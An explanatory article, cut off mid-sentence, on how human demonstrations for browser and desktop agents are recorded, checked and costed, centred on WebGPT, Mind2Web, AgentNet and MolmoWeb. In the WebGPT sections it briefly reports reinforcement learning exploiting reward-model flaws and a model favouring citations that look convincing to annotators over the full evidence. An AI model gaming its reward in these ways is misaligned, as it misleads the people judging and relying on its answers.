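# Human-Demonstration Datasets for Web and Tool Use: Data Integrity and Labour Cost

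## What a demonstration dataset is and why tool-using models need one

A demonstration dataset for tool use is a collection of recorded sessions, called demonstrations, in which people carry out tasks with software. The software, or tool, can be a web browser, a desktop program or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). A company or university lab pays someone to look up an answer, fill in a form or compare prices, records what the person saw and did at each moment, and trains a language model to imitate those actions. The people paid to record, label or review the data are called annotators.

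A language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It only produces text, so it cannot open a web page by itself. To use a tool, it needs a second program that turns some of its text into actions and passes the results back.

### The agent loop

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* illustrates tool use with a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and the definition of a tool named get_weather. The model outputs a request for get_weather with "Paris" as the location. The application runs that request, gets back 25 degrees and sends the figure to the model, which then writes its reply. A longer task repeats the request and result as often as necessary. The model itself executes nothing. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives only a description of the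 tool and the tool's results, not its code.

An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind, and a browser agent differs only in its inputs and outputs. *MolmoWeb*, a browser agent built at the Allen Institute for AI (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026), receives the task instruction, a screenshot of the current page and a list of its recent actions. It outputs the next action, the browser executes it, and the loop repeats with a screenshot of the changed page.

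An observation is what the model or person sees before acting, such as page text, a screenshot or a tool's reply. The action space is the full list of actions a model may take. In *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for desktop agents, the action space covers everything a mouse and keyboard can do, and the agent must write each action as a valid line of Python code, such as moveTo(x, y). *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses only three operations on web pages: click, type and select an option. If an action space leaves out right-clicking, training cannot teach the model to do it.

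A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end, whether a person or a model produced it. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trajectory as an instruction followed by pairs of a computer state and the action taken in that state. The last action marks the task as finished, either as a success or a failure.

### Why text alone was not enough in 2021

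WebGPT was an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. It was built on GPT-3, which had already been through pretraining, the first phase of learning from general text. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues explain in *WebGPT* (2021) that they collected demonstrations because a model with only pretraining did not know the format of valid commands and so could not use the browser.

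GPT-3 could hardly have learned the browser's command format from the public web, because OpenAI had designed the browser for the project. To follow a link, the model had to write "Clicked on link" and the link's number, in the past tense, but to run a search it had to write "Search" and the query, in the present. The browser treated any other text, such as "Click link 3", as an invalid action, which it ignored but still counted towards the maximum number of actions.

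Nakano and colleagues credit pretraining with much of the underlying ability GPT-3 needed, including reading comprehension and composing an answer from several passages. The demonstrations had to supply only the commands and some sense of how a person searches, which probably helps explain why about 6,000 of them were as effective as they were.

Current models can often use a new tool from its description alone, so demonstrations now serve more to make a model reliable at long or awkward tasks than to teach it a command format. A developer supplies the tool's name, a sentence or two on its purpose and a schema listing its inputs. OpenAI still relies on training here, because it inserts these definitions into the prompt in a syntax on which it has trained its models. Anthropic goes further for a few standard tools, including the browser and the desktop, and has optimised its Claude models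 on thousands of successful trajectories that use those exact tools. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better when using them.

Tool descriptions also have gaps. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) notes that real tools are often underspecified and badly documented, so an agent has to learn their behaviour by trying them. A model that can call every tool correctly may still fail the task. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks using 220 real tools, with prompts that did not name the tools, and classed 63.3% of the failures as cognitive and 36.7% as failures of tool handling. Overall competence is now high but incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

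### Learning by imitation

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current observation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* as turning imitation into ordinary supervised learning, where each recorded action serves as the correct answer for the situation that preceded it.

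The method is older than language models. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a fixed route. The simulator logged about 90,000 control actions and the aircraft's state, and a learning program reduced each pilot's log to rules such as "if the nose is level and the plane is moving, pull back on the stick". These rules flew the plane more smoothly than the pilots had, because the program removed the pilots' inconsistent corrections.

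For a language model, training minimises a loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. Let I be the instruction, oₜ the observation at step t and aₜ the action the demonstrator took there. For a demonstration of T steps, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(aₜ | I, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), summed from t = 1 to T,

where p is the probability the model assigns to that action, given the instruction and everything that has happened so far. Suppose the instruction is to book a table for two on Friday at 7 pm, and an annotator does it in three actions. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

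| Observation | Demonstrator's action | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant's home page | Click "Reservations" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Empty booking box | Type "Friday 7 pm, 2 people" | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| One free table and a "Confirm" button | Click "Confirm" | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total loss is 1.02. Most of it comes from the home page, where the untrained model gives half its probability to other actions, perhaps opening the menu. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise all three probabilities. If they reach 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss drops to 0.17. Because the model writes each action as a string of tokens, the log probability of an action is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The objective is therefore the same as in pretraining, applied to the demonstrator's actions.

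In practice, developers shorten the history. WebGPT's model received a new text summary at each step and had no other memory of its earlier actions. MolmoWeb's model receives its last ten actions with the current screenshot.

A long-standing worry about cloning is what happens after a mistake. If a clone errs on 1% of steps on pages the demonstrator also saw, its chance of making at least one error in a 20-step task is about 18%, assuming errors are independent. It may then face a page that appears in no demonstration, where its error rate could be anything. Bain and Sammut found that a clone could fail entirely in situations outside its training data.

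In the usual analysis, the lost reward is at most R × H × ε, where R is the total reward available for the task, H the number of steps and ε the error rate on the demonstrator's own states. If reward accrues at every step, R grows with H, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues show that this is too pessimistic for the logarithmic loss above. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number needed grows only linearly. If the total reward also stays fixed however long the task is, the number doesn't grow with length at all. Booking a table roughly fits this last case, since the reward depends only on whether the booking is made.

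These results assume that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Annotators are also less consistent than the results require. Even in the flight simulator, Bain and Sammut had to learn from one pilot at a time, since each pilot could fly the same plan differently. Foster and colleagues prove that, for demonstrators who vary, the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when reward accrues at every step. Long tasks are therefore still a reason to want many demonstrations, or at least clean ones.

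### Four checks of data integrity

Nothing in the loss refers to whether the table was booked. Behaviour cloning has no reward signal, and every recorded action counts as correct. If the annotator typed "Saturday" by mistake, training makes "Saturday" more probable. The quality of the model therefore depends on the record, and data integrity is the degree to which that record shows actions really taken, replies really received and a task really completed, with a known origin. It comes down to four checks:

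1. Execution: the tool carried out the recorded action.
2. Observation: the recorded observation is what the tool returned at that point.
3. Outcome: the end of the session meets the instruction.
4. Origin: it is known who or what chose the actions.

Execution is rarely in doubt for a live recording, though a click logged while a page was still loading may have had no effect. It matters far more for text that only looks like a session, because a person or a model can write a request to a booking service and a plausible confirmation without contacting the service.

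The observation check is easier if the dataset keeps more than the model will need. Deng and colleagues stored the full page and the network traffic behind each step of Mind2Web, so that others could replay a task offline and see what the website had sent. A subtler problem is that a genuine observation can be paired with the wrong action, because people take time to react. A pilot takes at least a second to react to a stimulus, so Bain and Sammut describe pairing each control action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier, though they admit that nobody could know exactly what the pilot had been reacting to.

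Reviewers find the most to correct when they check a demonstration's outcome. Deng and colleagues reviewed all 2,411 tasks that their annotators had demonstrated and discarded 61. In 390 of the 2,350 they kept, about one in six, they rewrote the task description to fit what the annotator had done, and in 187 they removed superfluous steps. The usual fault was therefore a mismatch between instruction and actions, and changing the instruction was often the easier fix. *Work2Skill* (2026), which contains 350 desktop demonstrations, was stricter and discarded recordings that left out key operations or ended in an incorrect state. A demonstration can pass this check even if some steps are wrong. Wang and colleagues deliberately accepted sessions containing mistakes because they thought a model could learn from them how to notice and repair an error. Some tasks also lack a clear end state. A restaurant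 confirms a booking, but someone has to judge whether a written answer to an open question is good enough.

A demonstration can be valid in every other respect and still not come from a human. If an annotator hands a booking task to a chatbot agent, the submitted session may contain real clicks, real pages and a real reservation, but the buyer who wanted human data has bought a model's behaviour. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), in which annotators judged individual steps of trajectories produced by models, forbade any use of language models during the work, and the organisers checked compliance extensively. The recording alone would not necessarily have revealed a violation.

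### From World of Bits to MolmoWebMix

Researchers collected browser demonstrations well before language models could make much use of them. For *World of Bits* in 2017, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions and record themselves answering them on real websites by keyboard and mouse. WebGPT applied the idea to a large language model with a text-only browser in 2021. Mind2Web, released by Deng and colleagues in 2023, covered a wider range of sites, with 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. AgentNet, which Wang and colleagues released with OpenCUA in 2025, moved from the browser to the whole desktop, with 22,625 human-recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. MolmoWebMix, the training data for MolmoWeb in 2026, combined 36,000 full human trajectories with more than 100,000 generated by models or scripts.

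## How WebGPT's demonstrations were collected and used

WebGPT had to answer open-ended questions in about a paragraph and back each answer with passages from the web. About 92% of the questions in its demonstrations came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Most of the others were trivia questions, school science questions and questions written by people trying out the model.

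Few ELI5 questions have a single correct answer that a program could check, so Nakano and colleagues paid for comparisons as well as demonstrations. In each comparison, a person read two answers to the same question, usually both written by models, and chose the better one.

### The browser and its commands

OpenAI built the browser on top of Microsoft's Bing search engine. The browser fetched each page, simplified it and converted it to plain text. Every link got a number, and every picture became its written description or, if it had none, the word "Image". A person or model could then act only through these commands:

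| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search *query* | Runs a Bing search and opens the results |
| Clicked on link *number* | Opens the page behind that link |
| Find in page: *text* | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote: *text* | Saves a passage as a reference |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up *1, 2 or 3* | Moves that many steps through the page |
| Top | Goes to the start of the page |
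| Back | Goes to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the written answer |
| End: Nonsense or End: Controversial | Stops browsing without an answer |

The action set is narrow, with no way to fill in a form, but it still suits its purpose. OpenAI's current web search tool logs three actions: search, open_page and find_in_page.

Quote is the important command for data integrity. The browser saved a quotation, along with the page's title and domain, only if the text appeared on the current page, so neither a person nor a model could invent one. To stop the model from copying an existing answer, the browser also removed all links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer.

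Browsing ended with an End command, or when the session reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the quotations. If there was at least one quotation, the model then wrote its answer from the question and the quotations, without access to the rest of the pages.

### One trajectory, step by step

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" Their example shows the session after four actions:

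1. At the start there is only the question. The first action is a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts".
2. The results appear as numbered links, each with a snippet of text. Numbering starts at 0, and link 1 leads to a post called "Gifts From Crows" on a birdwatching blog. The second action opens it.
3. The text of the post appears. The third action quotes a sentence from it, which claims that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.
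4. The fourth action is Back, which returns to the search results.

Nakano and colleagues print the next observation, with the web page text abridged. The model receives the question, the saved quotation and its source, the four past actions, the title of the current page, the scrollbar position, the visible text of the search results and the number of actions left (96). The text ends with the words "Next action", and the model has to continue it. A sensible continuation would be "Clicked on link 0", which leads to a page on making friends with crows, because the saved quotation establishes only that crows give gifts and the question was how to train them to do so.

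Each observation of this kind and the demonstrator's next command form one training example for behaviour cloning, and the final written answer forms another, so a single demonstration yields many examples. Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) repeated the WebGPT collection in Chinese for *WebCPM*, using a very similar browser. Their annotators averaged 22.9 actions per question, with 2.5 searches and 3.3 pages opened.

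### What the demonstrators saw

That block of text would be tiresome for a person to work from, so OpenAI gave its demonstrators a graphical version with essentially the same information and actions. Cloning depends on this match. If the demonstrators had been able to see the photographs on a page, they might have followed a link because of one, and the model would have had to learn a choice whose reason was missing from its input.

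The model had no memory between steps, so its text included a list of past actions. The demonstrators' screen left this list out because people can remember what they have just done. But a demonstrator who has read a page without quoting from it still knows what it said, whereas the model's list shows only that someone opened it. If that knowledge shaped the demonstrator's next search, the record doesn't contain the reason for that search.

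Scrolling was the other exception. The model could scroll two or three steps at once to save actions, but demonstrators could scroll only one step at a time, as people are used to doing. OpenAI later merged their repeated scrolls, so three scrolls down appear in the data as a single command, "Scrolled down 3", and the two screens in between are dropped. This makes the record slightly less literal, but probably does no harm.

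### Who did the work, and how long it took

OpenAI first hired 10 freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, and then 46 more through the data-labelling company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of the 56 supplied about half of all the data. Nakano and colleagues report average times for both tasks, from which the total hours follow:

| Task | Number | Average time | Total |
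|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,209 | 15 minutes | about 1,550 hours |
| Comparisons | 21,548 | 10 minutes | about 3,590 hours |

The total is about 5,140 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person, excluding training, trials and the researchers' time. If the five busiest annotators' share of the hours matched their share of the data, they worked about 500 hours each.

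About 70% of the annotation labour went into judging answers and 30% into showing the model how to browse. Nakano and colleagues trained on about 16,000 of the answer comparisons and kept about 5,500 for evaluation. The training comparisons alone took about 2,670 hours, well over half of the time spent on training data. OpenAI was already paying its annotators mostly to review model output, although WebGPT is usually cited as an early case of learning from demonstrations.

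A full comparison took about ten minutes because it had many steps. The annotator read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well each claim was supported and whether it was relevant. The annotator then did the same for the second answer, gave several ratings comparing the two, and finally judged which was more useful overall. For most of the project, OpenAI required the intermediate steps only a tenth of the time. It trained on the final judgment alone, because using the other ratings as well had not clearly helped. It also ignored the difference between "better" and "much better", which left three possible values for each label.

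OpenAI paid annotators by the hour rather than by the task, so they had no financial reason to rush. Candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. To test annotators on comparisons, the researchers completed about 100 themselves and gave the same ones to every annotator. Annotators agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, counting a verdict of "equally good" as half an agreement with a verdict for either side. Both rates were well above the roughly 50% that random verdicts would score.

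No such rate exists for demonstrations, since two people can answer the same question well by different routes. Qin and colleagues checked theirs more heavily, with eight inspectors reviewing the work of 23 annotators. They threw out 25% of the sessions, for reasons such as typing errors in the searches or quoted passages that were irrelevant, insufficient or wrong. OpenAI's annotators may have been better or worse, but the figure gives an idea of how often genuine live sessions can go wrong.

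### Four training methods

Nakano and colleagues combined four methods, starting from GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Behaviour cloning came first and used the demonstrations. It taught the model to operate the browser and to write an answer from quotations.

Reward modelling used the comparisons. A reward model is a model that gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people will like it. OpenAI made one by taking the cloned model, replacing its text output with a single number and training it so that the answers people had preferred scored higher. The scores have a definite meaning. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

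P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The cloned model then browsed and answered questions on its own, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty limited how far it moved from the behaviour it had learned by cloning.

The last method, rejection sampling or "best-of-n", involves no further training. The model answers the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the reward model selects the highest-scoring answer. This requires no additional human labour, but best-of-64 involves generating 64 answers for each one used.

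The cloned model worked best with best-of-64 sampling and no reinforcement learning. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter version with best-of-64 to the same model without it 68% of the time. They preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning alone to the same baseline 58% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the web is unpredictable, so a model with 64 attempts can visit many more sites and choose with hindsight. They also suggest that reinforcement learning can more easily exploit flaws in the reward model, producing answers that score well without being better.

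OpenAI later made reinforcement learning central to its approach. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model behind its deep research product learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, while another model graded its responses against known answers or written rubrics. For WebGPT, annotators had spent 3,590 hours on that grading.

### Why imitation alone should stop at 50%

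Annotators compared the best WebGPT model's answers with answers that demonstrators had written using the same browser, and preferred the model's 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. OpenAI also compared the model's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, but for this test it removed the model's references and hired new annotators with much shorter instructions. These annotators preferred the model's answers 69% of the time.

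If cloning worked perfectly, the model's answers would be good and bad in the same proportions as the demonstrators', so a judge shown one of each would be expected to prefer the model's half the time. OpenAI attributes the model's higher rate, 56%, to the human feedback in the comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues add that imitation might still pass 50% "by producing a less noisy policy", where a policy is the rule by which a model chooses its actions. People misspell searches and open the wrong link. If these mistakes are rare and random, a model can learn what the demonstrators usually do without copying the mistakes, much as the cloned autopilots in the 1992 flight experiment flew more smoothly than their pilots.

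Later work by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Transcendence*, examines when a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They consider a model trained on many experts who all face the same situations. If the model learns perfectly, its behaviour is the average of theirs, which cannot beat the best expert. The model can do so only at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how strongly it favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1 it samples in proportion to what it has learned, and near 0 it always takes the most probable option, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. In chess tests, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its training games.

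A majority vote removes only the mistakes that the experts don't share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from artificial experts who each knew some of a set of invented facts and got the rest wrong at random. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

WebGPT met these conditions poorly. Five people supplied half of its data, so the model would learn any habit they shared, such as trusting a certain kind of website, as the normal way to do the job. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature can remove them even with a single demonstrator. But WebGPT ran at a temperature of 0.8, which has a weak effect, raising a 60% probability for one of two options to about 62%.

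As a rough estimate from the published results, the cloned model's answers without best-of-64 would have been preferred to the demonstrators' about 37% of the time. Best-of-64 answers were preferred to the cloned model's 68% of the time and to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. On the reward model's scale, these are leads of 0.75 and 0.24 points, which put the cloned model about 0.51 points below the demonstrators. The estimate assumes that results from separate comparisons can be added up in this way, which is not always true of human preferences. Still, it is close to what Qin and colleagues measured. Their system, which relied on imitation and used models of up to 10 billion parameters, gave answers at least as good as the human ones in 32.5% of cases. Their measure is more generous because it counts a tie as a full success, but their models were also much smaller. There is no sign in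 either project that removing noise was enough to bring imitation up to the human level.

### What more demonstrations would have bought

Nakano and colleagues also trained models on an eighth, a quarter and half of the demonstrations, and scored the results with a separate reward model. Each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13 to the score. By the formula above, people would prefer a model with a 0.13 lead about 53% of the time.

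Each doubling of the dataset takes twice as many hours as the one before, for about the same gain. An eighth of the dataset is about 780 demonstrations, or 190 hours of work. The other 1,360 hours covered three doublings and raised the reward model score by about 0.39, which means people would prefer the model trained on the full dataset to the one trained on an eighth of it about 60% of the time. The next doubling would have taken another 1,550 hours, and people would have preferred the resulting model to the full-dataset model 53% of the time. The one after that would have taken 3,100 hours for the same gain.

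If the cloned model was about half a point below the demonstrators, matching them would have taken about four more doublings of the number of demonstrations, to about 99,000 demonstrations and 25,000 hours. This assumes that a trend measured on at most 6,000 demonstrations would continue that far. According to the argument about imitation, progress would also stop once the model matched the demonstrators. Best-of-64, which outperformed the demonstrators, used about 2,670 hours of comparisons.

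The first demonstrations were indispensable, because the reward model started as a copy of the cloned model and nobody could compare the models' answers until a model could browse well enough to produce them. Comparisons also had diminishing returns, since each doubling of their number raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%. Best-of-64 improves answers by using extra computation on every question, whereas more demonstrations would have added none after training. OpenAI's division of labour still looks sensible. It bought enough demonstrations to get the model working and put most of the remaining hours into comparisons.

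Making the model bigger also helped, but less. Doubling the number of parameters raised the score by roughly 0.09, which corresponds to a preference of about 52%.

### Genuine quotations from bad sources

WebGPT's demonstrations had good data integrity. A real browser carried out every action, each observation was what the browser returned, and OpenAI knew who had done the work. The Quote command ensured that each quotation appeared on the page, but none of these measures ensured that the page itself was reliable.

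One demonstrator's answer shows that an accurate quotation from a respectable-looking source can still contain an absurd claim. Asked why people consider certain words bad, the demonstrator quoted a Dictionary.com article claiming that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would be tens of thousands of years. The demonstrator repeated the claim in the answer and gave a book from 1854 as an example.

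The model had the same weakness on a larger scale. Nakano and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether wishing for something brings success, it replied that one can "make a wish come true by the power of thought", and it had found a page that supported this. The researchers suspect the cause was a change in the type of question. The instructions told demonstrators to use trustworthy sources, but ELI5 questions rarely invite misconceptions, so the demonstrations would have contained few examples of someone rejecting a plausible page.

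Cherry-picking is a separate problem that came more from the comparisons than from the demonstrations. Checking facts independently would have been slow and subjective, so OpenAI asked annotators only whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. This made the task manageable, but it let a model score well by citing references that annotators would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence as a whole. Selecting the best of 64 answers by a score learned from those judgments presumably favours such references even more.

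Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They asked it about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrasing the question about each in three ways. Questions that took the false belief for granted, such as why the government faked the moon landing, tended to get inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones. They treat the result as suggestive because the experiment had only 60 questions.

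Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, each with the question, the quotations, the two answers and the verdict. The comparisons show what a model quoted but not what it searched for or which pages it saw and did not use. Qin and colleagues built WebCPM partly because WebGPT's interface and browsing data were not public.

Later systems share this weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports written by 14 language models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations and got worse as the models searched more. The paper therefore recommends that designers favour understanding each source well over covering more sources. The web has also changed since OpenAI's annotators browsed it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that ChatGPT,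 Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% appeared to be AI-generated.

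## How a session is recorded, and what the record leaves out

WebGPT's sessions were easy to record because every action in its text browser was already a written command. On an ordinary computer, by contrast, a person booking a table moves the mouse in a curve, presses keys one at a time and waits for pages to load, while the screen changes many times a second. A recording tool has to turn this stream into the separate observations and actions that behaviour cloning needs.

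### From raw events to state-action pairs

Wang and colleagues built the AgentNet Tool to record the desktop sessions in AgentNet. It runs in the background on the annotator's own computer while they work as usual. It captures a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, which lists the on-screen elements as structured text and was originally meant for screen readers. A browser plugin also saves the HTML of web pages.

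A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, too many for a model to learn from efficiently, so the tool merges them by fixed rules. Consecutive key presses become one string of text. A key pressed with Ctrl becomes a single hotkey. Scroll-wheel turns in one direction become one scroll with a total distance, and a mouse movement that leads to a click or a drag keeps only its start and end points.

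Suppose the instruction is to give an open note the title "rent" and save it. This invented log shows what the annotator's computer might register:

| Time in seconds | Raw events | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.62 | The pointer moves from the bottom of the screen to the title box | 48 |
| 0.71 to 0.79 | The left mouse button goes down and up | 2 |
| 1.60 to 2.30 | The keys r, e, n and t go down and up | 8 |
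| 3.10 to 3.40 | Ctrl goes down, S goes down and up, Ctrl goes up | 4 |

The 62 events become three state-action pairs:

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| The note with an empty title box, and the pointer at the bottom of the screen | click(412, 366) |
| The title box with a cursor in it | write("rent") |
| The title box containing "rent" | hotkey("ctrl", "s") |

The tool then adds a last screenshot, paired with the action that ends the task.

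For each observation, the tool has to pick one frame of the video. The frame at 0.71 seconds, when the button went down, shows where the click will land because the pointer is already on the title box. A model trained on such frames could predict nearly every click from the pointer's position, without reading the instruction. That method fails when the model works on its own, because the pointer is then wherever the model's previous action left it.

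To avoid leaking the answer, the tool starts at the moment the pointer began to move and searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame. This helps with the observation check, because the frame shows roughly what the annotator saw when deciding where to click. If a menu opened while the annotator's hand was moving, the chosen frame would presumably miss it, but that is a much smaller fault than a leaked answer.

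The execution check is fairly secure because the events come from a computer in actual use. Annotators can also inspect each action before uploading. The tool shows them a description, a short video clip and the text of the clicked element, taken from the accessibility tree or the HTML. If it finds too little text, it uses a GPT model to guess what the element was.

The outcome check is looser. Reviewers rated every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, but the criteria Wang and colleagues list are clarity of the goal, diversity and complexity. A session could do well on all three and still end with the note unsaved. A language model later scored how well each session's actions matched its goal.

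### Two ways to record a browser

Gupta and colleagues recorded MolmoWeb's human sessions with a Chrome extension that logs clicks, scrolls and keystrokes and takes screenshots. They gave annotators each task as a list of steps, such as going to walgreens.com, searching for coffee, filtering for the brand Lavazza and for pickup, and opening the most relevant product. Annotators ticked off each step as they finished it, and ended with a written answer or a confirmation. If a step was impossible, for instance because the site had no such filter, they recorded their best attempt and explained the problem in a note.

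A reviewer then checked that the session completed the task and that the extension had captured it correctly. Sessions that failed went back for revision or a new recording. This is a stronger outcome check than AgentNet's, since the reviewer can compare the session with a list of steps. The ticks also mark where each step begins and ends, so Gupta and colleagues could cut their 36,000 human sessions into 116,000 short ones that each demonstrate a single skill, such as applying a filter.

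MolmoWeb's weak point was the observation check, because the extension could miss an event or a screenshot. It took single screenshots and couldn't recover one it missed, so annotators had to wait after each action until the page had loaded and the extension had taken its screenshot, or take one by hand. A warning appeared if they worked too fast. The AgentNet Tool avoids this problem by recording video continuously and choosing frames afterwards.

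Deng and colleagues first had Mind2Web's annotators practise the task without recording it. The annotators explored the site, closed pop-up windows and solved any CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They then returned to the homepage, reset anything they had changed and began the recorded demonstration, during which they did not operate the website directly.

At each step, the annotator clicked an element on the page. The tool highlighted the element but blocked the click. In a second window, the annotator chose an operation, such as clicking, typing or hovering, and the tool carried it out in the browser. This must have been slow, but it makes the execution check very reliable, because the program that records an action also performs it.

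For actions with effects on the outside world, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment, annotators could choose "Click (Fake)", which recorded a click without executing it. This kept businesses from receiving appointments that nobody meant to keep. However, it also means that the record contains clicks that never happened and doesn't show how the website would have responded. The outcome check for these tasks assumes that the last click would have worked. The final dataset also labels hovering and pressing Enter as "Click".

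One of the researchers then reviewed each demonstration and passed any doubtful ones to the first author. They cut superfluous steps, such as closing advertisements. As a result, the demonstrations show people who already know which steps to take, on pages where the pop-ups are already closed.

### Reasons written after the fact

None of these tools records why an annotator took an action. The recorded click is the same whether an annotator chose Friday because the restaurant was full on Saturday or because Friday came first in the list. Wang and colleagues found that this made their data weak for training. A model trained directly on state-action pairs alone, from about 27,000 sessions, completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld.

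They therefore added a reasoning trace to each step, meaning text placed before the action that states why to take it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the traces in three roles:

- The reflector compares the screenshots before and after an action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. It describes what a correct step changed, and explains what was wrong with a bad one. It also checks that the generator's text agrees with the screenshot and the recorded action.
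- The generator writes the reasoning for a step. It receives the goal, the earlier actions and reflections, the screenshots and the action the annotator took. For mouse actions it also gets a red marker on the spot and an enlarged picture of the area around it.
- The summarizer rewrites vague goals in precise terms, and scores the session for efficiency, difficulty and how well the actions match the goal.

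The generator is given the right action before it starts writing, so its trace is a plausible explanation of what the annotator did, not a report of what the annotator thought. This may be an advantage for training. The annotator may have acted on something remembered from an earlier visit to the site, which the trained model would have no access to. The generator has to base its explanation mostly on the goal, the history and the screen, which the trained model will also have.

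Still, the traces complicate the origin check. The term "human demonstration" is accurate for the actions in AgentNet, MolmoWeb's human data and Mind2Web, but not for everything stored with them. In AgentNet, a model wrote the reasons for the actions and some of the final wording of the goals. In MolmoWeb's human data, people wrote some of the tasks and language models wrote others, and models also rephrased the instructions at several levels of detail. Mind2Web's annotators saw ten task ideas from ChatGPT before proposing their own, though they were not allowed to copy them.

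A full trace has three levels: a description of the screen, a thought about what to do next, and a short statement of the action. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the traces in several experiments. The results below are from 2025 and are for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

| What changed | What stayed the same | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Short traces became longer ones with reflection on errors | The same 17,000 sessions | 11.5% to 15.3% |
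| Training on thoughts and actions became training on a mixture of all the levels | The training recipe | 13.1% to 18.5% |
| 7,000 sessions became 27,000 | The kind of traces | 9.8% to 18.5% |
| The model began to write a thought before each action | The trained model | 16.9% to 18.5% |

Reasoning may not account for the whole rise from 4.4% to the best score of 18.5%, because the two training recipes seem to have differed in other ways. In the cleanest test of reasoning, better traces for the same 17,000 sessions added 3.8 points. Going from 7,000 to 27,000 sessions added 8.7 points, or about 4.5 for each doubling. By this rough estimate, the better traces helped slightly less than doubling the data would. Most of the added sessions came from Windows and macOS, while OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, so the same number of Ubuntu sessions might have helped more.

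These experiments do not compare training with and without traces on the same sessions. But a model trained on 17,000 sessions with short traces scored 11.5%, more than twice the score of a model trained on bare pairs from 27,000 sessions. Even simple reasoning therefore probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

Once trained, the model scored only 1.6 points lower when it acted without writing any thoughts. This would suggest that the traces help mainly by improving what the model learns, and less by making it think before each action. But the difference is too small to be sure of, because when Wang and colleagues ran another of their 7-billion-parameter models three times on the same benchmark, its scores ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%.

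Gupta and colleagues also added thoughts to MolmoWeb's human sessions after recording, and they suspect that the style and quality of these thoughts made the sessions less useful. Their finished model's actions don't always match its thoughts. For example, it may write that it needs to type some text and press Enter, then press Enter without typing anything.

### Mistakes, detours and recovery

In 2010, the machine-learning researchers Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved how costly it can be for a clone to stray onto pages that no demonstration contains. As before, let H be the number of steps in a task and ε the chance that the clone errs on a step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. In the worst case, the clone gets every step wrong after its first error. The chance that the first error comes at step t is at most ε, and such an error spoils H − t + 1 steps. The expected number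 of spoiled steps is therefore at most

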